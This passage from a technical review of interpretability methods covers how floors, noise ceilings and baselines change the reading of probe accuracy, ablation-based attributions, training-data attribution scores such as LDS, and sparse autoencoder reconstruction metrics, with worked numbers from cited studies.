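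In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves, represents the state of the board. Garg's floor used a record of who placed each disc and when, without working out any flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

| What the probe predicts for each square | Type of probe | Floor | Accuracy | U |
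|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a record of the placements, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But a probe for "mine" (the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent), which Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows that the network does track them. Black is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a network that represents the board from the mover's side has no fixed direction for black that a linear probe could find. A score below the floor is therefore evidence against one way of reading the activations, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

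Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. On most of their datasets, predicting truth from wording alone is about as accurate as guessing. Statements that compare two numbers are an exception. Wording alone gives accuracies, or floors, of 0.97 and 0.99 on these, so a probe's high accuracy after training on them is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Testing the probe on a different kind of statement gives better evidence. After training on number comparisons, the published probes classified Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while the floor for the same transfer was 0.49.

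Other transfers were less successful, and U is meaningless for them. After training on "larger than" statements and testing on "smaller than" statements, the floor was 0.00. Wording that makes a statement true in one set makes it false in the other, so a predictor that learned from wording got every answer wrong. The probes scored 0.07 for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for Llama-2-70B. Because guessing would score 0.50, beating a floor of zero doesn't show that a probe works, and Garg compares such probes with chance instead.

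The user-attribute study by Chen and colleagues (2024) has the weakest support. Their probes estimated a user's characteristics from Llama-2-Chat's activations, taken either after a prompt asking about the user or at the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Text floor | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
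| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Word and letter counts predict the users' attributes as well as the probes do. The conversations came from language models playing users with given attributes, so the text contained many clues to those attributes. When Garg fitted the floor on conversations from one language model and tested it on those from another, it fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the clues were habits of the model that wrote the text. The headroom in the table is at most 0.08, so differences of a few points between probe and floor give values of U from 0.27 to −1.17, which are almost uninformative. Llama-2-Chat may well represent its users, but we can't tell from these conversations.

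### Earlier safeguards

Researchers had long suspected that high probe scores could be too easy to get, and had developed several safeguards. These safeguards test different things, so a probe can pass one and fail another.

| Safeguard | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The same probe with real and random labels | How well the probe can memorise |
| Random-network baseline | The same probe on trained and untrained networks | What training adds |
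| Conditional probing | A baseline with and without the activations | What the activations add to the baseline |
| Description-length probing | The number of bits needed to convey the labels | How easily a probe can learn them from the activations |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each distinct word a part of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was barely more accurate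 on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

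That possibility also weakens the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the random labels. Each label is determined by the word's identity, which activations often reveal, so a high score on random labels may partly reflect the activations and not only the probe. Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity altogether, arguing that if the purpose is to measure how much information the activations contain, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

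To set a floor, researchers instead fit the same range of flexible predictors to the simple inputs, so whatever flexibility alone can achieve also raises the floor.

Random-network baselines show what a probe can find in an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) applied them to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word representations but had random weights above them. A probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the trained network and still reached 95.7% on the random one. The gap was wider for phrase types, such as noun phrases, at 86.4% against 77.6%.

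Sometimes training barely changes a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates molecules. Its probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had an effect that these probes could not detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead fish. To run the test, a researcher applies the same analysis to many randomised networks and checks how often their scores match the trained network's. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05. A researcher can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained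 network, and each choice tests a different explanation for the score.

A probe's score on an untrained network is not a floor in Garg's sense, because the network receives the whole input. The information ceiling is the same for trained and untrained networks, so comparing their probe scores shows whether training made the information easier to read. A floor based on restricted inputs instead shows whether the activations contain anything beyond those inputs.

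Conditional probing comes closest to Garg's floor. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a fault in simply subtracting a baseline's score from the score for the activations. In the income example, suppose the activations contain all the clues about investment income but have lost the salary. They predict total income with an R² of 0.4, which is below the floor of 0.5, so U is −0.25. Yet they contain exactly what the researcher was looking for. Conditional probing fits one probe to the baseline and another to the baseline and activations together:

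conditional gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline)

In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is all of the headroom. Garg shows that U can understate what activations add to O but cannot overstate it, if the reference points are exact and every predictor is the best possible. Any difference between the two measures is information that O contains and the activations have lost.

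ELMo's first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word representations at the bottom of the network, and its second layer gave 0.16 bits more, which suggests that the second layer loses information. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word representations already contained.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that activations never contain more information than the input sentence. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but hardly anyone could use it. They therefore measure *usable information*, the amount that a stated family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Processing can increase usable information, so it is worth measuring how easy a network makes a property to read.

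Conditional probing does not provide a ceiling for the gain it measures, however. In Garg's meta-analysis experiment, with linear predictors throughout, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 after the shift, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 before and after the shift. Without the headroom estimate, the drop in gain would look like a worse representation.

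Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to predict the labels, as well as how accurate the predictions are. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small batch, and both fit the same probe to it. She then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, so that labels to which the probe assigns high probability take few bits. After each batch, they refit the probe on everything sent so far. If the labels follow simply from the activations, the probe soon predicts well and the message is short. Another version sends the probe's weights and includes their bits in the message length.

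With that version, Voita and Titov found that encoding the real part-of-speech labels from ELMo's first layer took 85 kilobits and encoding random labels took 470, although the accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5% and 91.9%. On the word representations below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but they took 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones. Which set of labels had the higher accuracy depended on the size and depth of the probe, while the real labels always took fewer bits.

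If the label is written in the input and passes straight through to the activations, the message will be short, so a short message does not show that the network computed the label. Description length therefore needs a floor too.

### Choosing the simple inputs

U depends on what the researcher counts as simple. In the Othello experiment, Garg used three increasingly rich descriptions of the moves. With only the move number and the position of the square, the floor was 0.62, and the nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 72% of the headroom. With the full record of placements, the floor rose to 0.80 and the probe recovered 45%. Both percentages are correct, but each is measured relative to a different floor.

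The choice of O matters less in other cases. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tables of data, on a chemical property and probed it for the energies of two electron orbitals. Garg tried four descriptions of the molecules as O, from a list of their atoms to a detailed physical summary. U stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 for one orbital and between 0.82 and 0.86 for the other. Garg recommends choosing O before seeing the probe's scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting results for a series of increasingly detailed ones.

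Recent studies often use several baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether activations reveal a text's authorship and compares its probes with word counts, letter counts, 14 statistics such as sentence length, and the network's input representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, tries four text-only classifiers and uses the best as its baseline. Using the best is stricter, because the floor is supposed to be the highest score that simple inputs can achieve.

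A smaller network can also supply the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe on a 70-billion-weight model to predict which prompts lead to an unusual type of response. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) was 0.87. A probe on a 1-billion-weight model that had never produced such responses still reached 0.72, because the prompts that led to them tended to be ambiguous. The 15-point gap might reflect something specific to the larger model's behaviour, or the larger model might represent the prompts in more detail.

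Floors based on letter or word counts have a deeper problem, because letter counts usually identify a place name completely, and a predictor with enough knowledge could look up the coordinates. In theory, the floor would then equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom. Garg acknowledges that these floors reflect limits on what a predictor can learn from the available examples, not on the information it receives. Scores above them show what the language model adds through its training or its computation. Measuring this contribution is sensible, but the result depends on the type of predictor and the number of examples, and a better predictor could raise the floor.

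### Errors in the floor and ceiling

A fitted predictor is rarely the best possible one, so estimated floors and ceilings both tend to be too low. Either error inflates U. In the income example, the floor was 0.5, the ceiling was 0.9 and the probe score was 0.7.

| Estimated floor | Estimated ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.9 (correct) | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
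| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The error can be large. In the meta-analysis experiment, the ceiling estimated with only linear predictors was 0.63 on the original data, while the exact value was 0.82. The linear probe's R² was 0.60, so U was 0.95 and the representation looked almost perfect. With the exact reference points, U would have been about 0.73.

A ceiling estimated with linear predictors is not a true upper limit, because the network can combine its inputs nonlinearly, and a linear probe on the result may outperform any linear predictor that uses the original inputs. A U above 1 may then mean only that the predictors used to estimate the ceiling were too weak.

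Setting an unknown ceiling to 1, as Garg did for the language models, lowers a positive U (bottom row of the table) and brings a negative U closer to zero. It cannot change whether a probe scores above or below the floor. For the geography and truth results, the ceiling of 1 lowers U and a floor that is too low raises it, so Garg treats those values as approximate and relies on comparing the probe directly with the floor when the headroom is small.

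### Information that the network may not use

Even a U of 1 would not show that the network uses the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts it as a common error in the field to measure whether a property is readable and then claim that the network computes or relies on it.

On the original data, the meta-analysis networks predicted the overall effect with errors within about 3% of those of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity. On the shifted data, their errors were 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's, even though the probes recovered as much of the headroom as before. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the networks had to infer the heterogeneity from weaker evidence. But Garg did not calculate the best result possible without knowing the heterogeneity, so it is unclear whether the networks also made poorer use of information that their activations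 still contained.

A probe cannot settle this, because it reads the activations without affecting what the network does with them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore follows its probe with an experiment that changes the representation directly and records whether the model's responses change too.

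## Attribution scores for inputs, components and training examples

Unlike a probe's score, an attribution is a claim about how much the network relied on a given sentence, component or training example to produce its output. The usual reference target is the measured effect of an ablation, and this measurement has a floor and a ceiling like any other.

### Estimated and measured effects

Measuring each part's effect takes a separate run, so many attribution methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. A researcher can ablate a sample of the parts to check whether the estimates rank them correctly.

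Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, did this while studying how a suggestion in the prompt changes a language model's reasoning. Their prompts described ethical dilemmas, with or without a remark that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the model's activations at each token, so that its predictions under one version of the prompt resembled those under the other. They scored each edit's contribution with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients as the edits grow from zero to full size. For each text, they then removed the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, one at a time. The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

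Large edits tend to matter more than small ones, so a method could score fairly well by tracking size alone. Ranking the edits by size gave median correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, which are the floors for this test. Integrated Gradients beats both floors, but by less than one would expect from its raw scores. The test also mixes five top-scored edits with five random ones, which makes them easier to rank than edits with similar scores.

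### Agreement between models about deleted sentences

Chlenski and colleagues used measured effects on both sides of the comparison. They wanted to know whether an open model can explain a model whose weights are secret, so one model's ablation effects served as the predictions and another's as the target. They measured a model's preference on each BoolQ question by its log-odds:

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

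A sentence's attribution is the log-odds for the full prompt minus the log-odds without that sentence. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, its log-odds are log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.22 and the attribution is 1.86. Computing the attribution requires only the probabilities of the two answers, which some companies reveal even when they keep the weights secret.

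The study covered five open models and six hosted ones from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Across the 55 pairs of models, the squared correlation (r²) between the two models' attributions had a median of 0.451 and ranged from 0.031 to 0.826.

Two models' attributions might agree even if neither model responds to the content of the sentences. Each prompt contains instructions, a passage and a question, and deleting the question affects any model differently from deleting a line of the passage. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences that shared some property other than their content, then recalculated r². Any agreement that remains after the shuffle comes from the shared property. They repeated the shuffle 100 times for each pair.

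| Attributions shuffled among sentences with | All sentences: median r² (highest) | Passage only: median r² (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffle | 0.451 (0.826) | 0.404 (0.853) |
| Nothing in common | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| The same prompt | 0.025 (0.050) | 0.040 (0.096) |
| The same role and position | 0.000 (0.004) | 0.000 (0.004) |
| The same role, position and correct answer | 0.086 (0.133) | 0.010 (0.016) |
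| The same role and position, and the same correct answer and model answers | 0.175 (0.266) | 0.017 (0.033) |

Role and position alone contribute nothing to the floor, because a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds depending on the answer. Adding the models' own answers raises the floor to 0.175. Nearly all of this comes from the question, since deleting it moves each model away from the answer it gave. With the question left out, the same shuffle gave only 0.017.

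The raw score is higher over all sentences than on the passage, but the passage gives better evidence that the models agree about content. If the medians came from a single pair with a ceiling near 1, the models' agreement would cover about 33% of the distance from baseline to ceiling over all sentences, or (0.451 − 0.175)/(1 − 0.175), and about 39% on the passage.

A floor can change how we read a score much more than this. For the open models, Chlenski and colleagues also measured how far each deletion moved the final activations, in any direction. The median r² was 0.843, but shuffling among sentences with the same role and position still gave a floor of 0.681, because deleting an instruction moves the activations of every model a long way. On passage sentences, agreement was 0.599 and the floor was 0.046.

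### Ruling out run-to-run noise

The noise ceiling comes from the five repeat runs. Both models' attributions can be noisy, so the ceiling on a pair's r² is the product of the two models' repeat correlations (the two-sided bound). The lowest ceiling was 0.913 (0.953 × 0.958), for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Dividing each pair's r² by its ceiling raised the median from 0.451 to 0.455.

Run-to-run noise therefore accounts for less than 1% of the gap between 0.451 and 1. If noise were the only reason two models agreed at just 0.451, each model's repeat runs would have to correlate at only about 0.67. The open models produced the same attributions in every run, and their median agreement was still only 0.399.

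Smaller deletions give the same result. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median over all pairs to 0.168. The median among the open models fell just as far, to 0.165, so the drop reflects real differences in how these models respond to the loss of a word, not just noise obscuring the usually small effect of one word.

The noise ceiling has to use the same data and the same type of correlation as the scores it is compared with. Two runs of GPT-4o correlated at 0.953 on the attributions but at 0.869 on their ranks. Many sentences have effects close to zero, so tiny fluctuations can reorder them. A study that scored explanations by rank correlation would need the lower figure as its ceiling.

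Repeat runs close together in time also miss slower changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeats, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed the hosted model. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the earlier run was 0.891. Median agreement across all pairs hardly changed, at 0.456 on the repeats, but agreement rose by as much as 0.058 for some pairs that included Gemini.

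Missing data are a bigger problem for the hosted models. These models return only the 19 most likely first tokens, and when a model is nearly certain of "true", every form of "false" can drop off the list. Chlenski and colleagues excluded those sentences, so the scores omit the cases where the hosted models were most confident. Filling the gaps with an extreme value would have lowered the median agreement between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. The lower figure is an artefact, because for GPT-4.1 the 15% of values that were filled in accounted for 81% of the variance. Repeating the runs fixes neither problem. The repeats also covered only sentence deletions on BoolQ, so the ceilings may not apply to the study's other tests.

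### When one model can explain another

A median does not show the large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. The two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time in the top third of prompts and 47% of the time in the rest.

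In the top third, random guessing would succeed 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question succeeds 63% of the time. Word overlap is the higher floor, and much of the agreement can be reached this way without a language model. Qwen still improves on word overlap, and its own attributions indicate where to trust it. The top third of prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer had no better a match rate than the rest, so confidence is not a useful guide to where to trust it.

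The method works mainly when Qwen answers "true", because one sentence in the passage often confirms that answer outright. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences cannot show the importance of missing information. This is a limit of the reference target, so a better explanation would not remove it.

### Attributions across training seeds

The eleven BoolQ models differ in size, design and training data. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) changed only the training seed. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 nine times on each of three tasks: identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the intent of a spoken command. The copies' average accuracy was at least 99.0% on each task. If the copies rely on the same parts of a recording, a reliable attribution method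 should highlight the same parts for each copy.

For each recording, the researchers calculated what share of the top 20% of attribution scores each pair of copies had in common. Shuffled scores would overlap by about 0.2 by chance. Most combinations of method and input had an overlap below 0.6. Integrated Gradients was usually the most consistent method, but its overlap was at or below 0.5 on most tasks. An overlap of 0.5 is only (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 38%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, was barely more consistent than shuffled scores at fine time resolution.

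A recording has 16,000 values per second, and each has a very small effect. Averaging the fine-grained scores over whole words did not help much, likely because a 10-millisecond gap leaves a word recognisable, so the effects of many small gaps do not add up to the effect of losing the word. Silencing whole words and measuring the effect directly did help, but only for spoken commands, where particular words determine the answer. Word-sized deletions were not consistently reliable for speaker and gender identification, which can use clues spread over the whole recording.

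Low overlap may arise because the method is noisy or because the copies learned to use different clues, as equally accurate networks sometimes do. Shen and colleagues assume that copies with such similar behaviour work in similar ways, so they blame the method. Running a method like LIME several times on one copy would help to separate the causes, because any disagreement between those runs could not come from the seed. Until someone does this, the overlap is a limit for claims about what wav2vec2 learns from a task, and is weaker evidence of how well an attribution describes any one copy.

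### A repeatable effect from the wrong ablation

A high ceiling shows that a measurement is repeatable, but the measurement can still be wrong if the program makes the same mistake every time. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such a mistake in existing code for ablating attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each layer. Each layer computes the outputs of its 12 heads, places them side by side, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them.

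To remove a head, a program should set that head's output to zero before mixing it with the other heads' outputs. The code that Huang audited zeroed values after the mixing, when every number already contained contributions from all 12 heads, so it deleted an arbitrary slice of their combined output. The mistake is easy to make because the mixed and unmixed outputs have the same size and the program runs without an error.

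Huang applied both versions to a copying task in which GPT-2 sees four random words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across the 144 ablations, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

Neither version contains any randomness, and when Huang reran the whole study, the results were identical apart from the time stamps, so a noise ceiling based on reruns would be 1 for both. An attribution method could come close to this ceiling against the faulty target and still reveal almost nothing about individual heads. The corrected ablation also gave stable results on different examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the data. A direct test of the code does catch the error, and Huang's tests confirm that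 the corrected ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged.

Even the correct ablation needs a floor, such as the effect of removing random heads, because removing any head may do some damage. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for five random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

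It is less clear whether these heads specialise in copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, but 7.8% of random draws showed a difference at least as large, and in a larger rerun 27.4% did. Accuracy could not have tested this, because GPT-2 got every arithmetic problem wrong before any ablation, so its accuracy could not fall. On copying, its accuracy was 99.5%, and it could lose a lot of confidence before its answers changed. Log-probability avoids both problems.

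Setting a head's output to zero also gives later layers activations that never occurred in training, so part of the effect may come from how unusual those activations are. That part is also perfectly repeatable. Huang could have checked for it by replacing the output with its average, but did not.

### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution can also concern training examples, as in the claim that a certain photograph made a classifier more likely to call a new picture a cat. The obvious ablation is to retrain the network without the photograph. But retraining normally uses a new seed, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that the effect of removing examples may be noisy and idiosyncratic in any single run. Most researchers therefore remove many examples at once and average over several runs.

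*Datamodels* (2022) prepared the way by training 100 networks on each subset of the data and averaging their outputs. A weighted sum over the examples in a subset predicted these averages almost perfectly. *TRAK* (2023) then introduced the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, which has become the standard test of training-data attribution. To calculate it, a researcher chooses a test input, draws M random subsets of the training data (usually half of it), and trains R networks on each subset with different seeds. For a subset S, the two quantities to compare are

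target: f̄(S) = the average output of the R networks on the test input

prediction: g(S) = the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in S

The LDS is the rank correlation between f̄ and g across the M subsets, averaged over many test inputs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a typical design of 64 subsets with three seeds each, for a total of 192 training runs.

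### Retraining noise and its ceiling

The output of one retrained network is the average output for its subset, F(S), plus noise ε from the training seed. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) apply Spearman's attenuation formula to this target. Let λ be the noise-to-signal ratio, Var(ε)/Var(F). Averaging R networks divides it by R, so the expected correlation is

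r_R = r / √(1 + λ/R)

where r is the correlation with the noise-free target F. A perfect attribution has r = 1, so the ceiling is 1/√(1 + λ/R). This is the square root of the Spearman–Brown formula in another notation.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ by training between 20 and 40 networks on each of several hundred subsets. The median λ was 3.43 for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. It was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task (QNLI) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The values for these two language models are plausibly lower because every copy of a language model started from the same pretrained weights, while the image classifiers started from random weights. The formula gives these ceilings.

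| Networks averaged per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These ceilings are for the ordinary correlation. If the data are roughly normal, as they were in the tests, the ceilings for rank correlation are up to about 0.02 lower.

The usual five networks per subset are enough for the two language models but not for CIFAR-10. An attribution method whose true correlation was 0.50 on all three would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10, 0.49 on QNLI and 0.48 on WikiText-2, so it might seem to work worse on images. But noise doesn't explain every low score. EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, scored 0.464 on WikiText-2 with five networks per subset. Correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.48, so the low score is mostly due to the method.

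Training more networks per subset raises the ceiling, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by adapting the across-trial variance method, treating networks trained on the same subset as the repeats. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two networks per subset was less biased than plain averaging with twenty. They could also estimate the usual five-network score from two networks per subset, with two to five times fewer training runs overall.

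A score with small error bars can still have this problem. *dattri* (2024) recalculated the LDS with five independent sets of subsets and found little variation, except for methods that scored close to zero. But retraining noise reduced the score for every set in the same way, so the five scores could agree closely and all be too low.

Using few subsets adds a separate bias, because rank correlations in small samples tend to be too close to zero. For normally distributed data with a true LDS of 0.50, the expected score is 0.41 with 4 subsets and 0.49 with 64. Averaging over thousands of test inputs does not remove this bias, since every input has the same one. With a correction, scores from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96.

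The attributions can also be noisy, because most methods compute them from one trained network and training with another seed would give different scores. Averaging attributions from several networks improves the predictions, so a resulting rise in LDS reflects a better attribution method. Averaging more retrained outputs can also raise LDS, but only by reducing noise in the target.

### Removing one example, or fixing the seed

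The same formula shows why tests that leave out a single example so often fail. If the effects of the examples are additive, keeping a random half of n examples produces about n/4 times as much signal variance as removing one at random. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so λ would rise from 3.43 to about 43,000 if the noise stayed the same. Even with 1,000 networks for each removed image, a perfect attribution would reach a correlation of only about 0.15.

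Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion without these figures in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Earlier studies had reported that influence functions, which estimate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in training, could not predict the result of removing it. They argue that the removal test is "not broken, just noisy", and that the low correlations do not show that the estimates are bad.

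Fixing the seed is another way to deal with the noise. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide an attribution's error into a reducible part, which is the distance between its prediction and the average output, and an irreducible part, which comes from random variation between training runs. They use the same initial weights and data order every time they retrain. This removes the irreducible part, so the ceiling is 1. The claim is then about what this particular network would have done if trained on different data, rather than what a training recipe tends to produce.

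MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run to calculate exactly how the output responds to a small change in each example's weight. When a random 1% of the data was dropped, it had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell as the dropped share grew towards 20%, because the calculation assumes that effects stay proportional to the change in weight. Because the target has no noise, this decline is due to error in the predictions.

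A score of 0.96 would be unattainable with independent seeds. Dropping 1% of the data produces about one twenty-fifth of the signal variance that dropping half does, so λ on CIFAR-10 would be near 87 and the ceiling for one network per subset about 0.11. This estimate is rough because it again assumes that effects add up and uses λ from a slightly different training setup. Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 may arise because the earlier methods were designed to predict the average over seeds and may miss how one seed's network responds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out, however, that averaging perfect predictions for many single networks would give a perfect prediction of the average.

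### Effects that the score leaves out

The LDS treats everything except the average output as noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the spread of outputs across seeds can be worth explaining too. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another point instead shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Flagging this second point would do little to raise an attribution's LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the score that compare whole distributions of outputs, which makes variation between seeds part of the target. These versions don't save computation, because measuring a distribution takes many training runs per subset.

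The score also assumes that contributions add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. If every subset contains exactly two groups, four of the six possible pairs give an output of 1, and the average output is two thirds among the pairs that contain any given group. Adding up individual scores then can't predict which pairs give 1, even without noise.

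In the paper's retraining experiment with twelve groups, a model that allowed for such combinations had a correlation of 0.164 with the outputs when it predicted them directly, but an LDS of only 0.031. Both numbers are low and come from only two seeds, so they are better evidence that the two measures can differ than of how good the model is. The noise ceiling would not reveal the problem because it is calculated as if a perfect prediction were available, whereas a sum of scores has a lower maximum whenever examples work in combination.

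Retraining hundreds of networks is too expensive for the largest language models, so some studies compare attribution methods with one another instead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models. Agreement on how to rank the training documents was moderate between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, and low between methods that used different kinds. The choice of method therefore affects the ranking, but without retrained models as a target, the comparison cannot show which ranking is closer to the truth.

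## Learned features and written explanations of activations

Attribution methods estimate how much a part of the network matters, but they do not show what its activations represent. To study that, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder and then have a language model describe its features. The autoencoder can lose information and the language model can misdescribe the features, so each step has its own scores.

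### Explained variance and loss recovered

Let h be the activations at one position in a text, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and h̄ their mean over many positions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, define explained variance as

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the numbers in a list and E averages over positions. This is the usual R² for a target made of many numbers.

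A reconstruction can be close to the original and still lose something the network needs. To check, researchers substitute ĥ for h while the network runs and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. The second score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the network's normal loss, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L_zero is the loss when every activation at that point is set to zero. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activations perfectly scores 100%.

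Zeroed activations are as unnatural here as in the attention-head ablations, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean activation as the zero point instead and describes this as a harder baseline to beat. Suppose a network's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the reconstruction. These numbers and those below are invented.

| Zero point | Loss at the zero point | Loss recovered |
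|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 13.0 | 0.98 |
| Activations set to their mean | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| A simple model that counts short runs of words | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The reconstruction is the same in every row. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a related score that compares the network's output distribution before and after the substitution, so it also detects changes that don't affect the average loss. A score of zero still corresponds to zeroed activations.

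### Different definitions of explained variance

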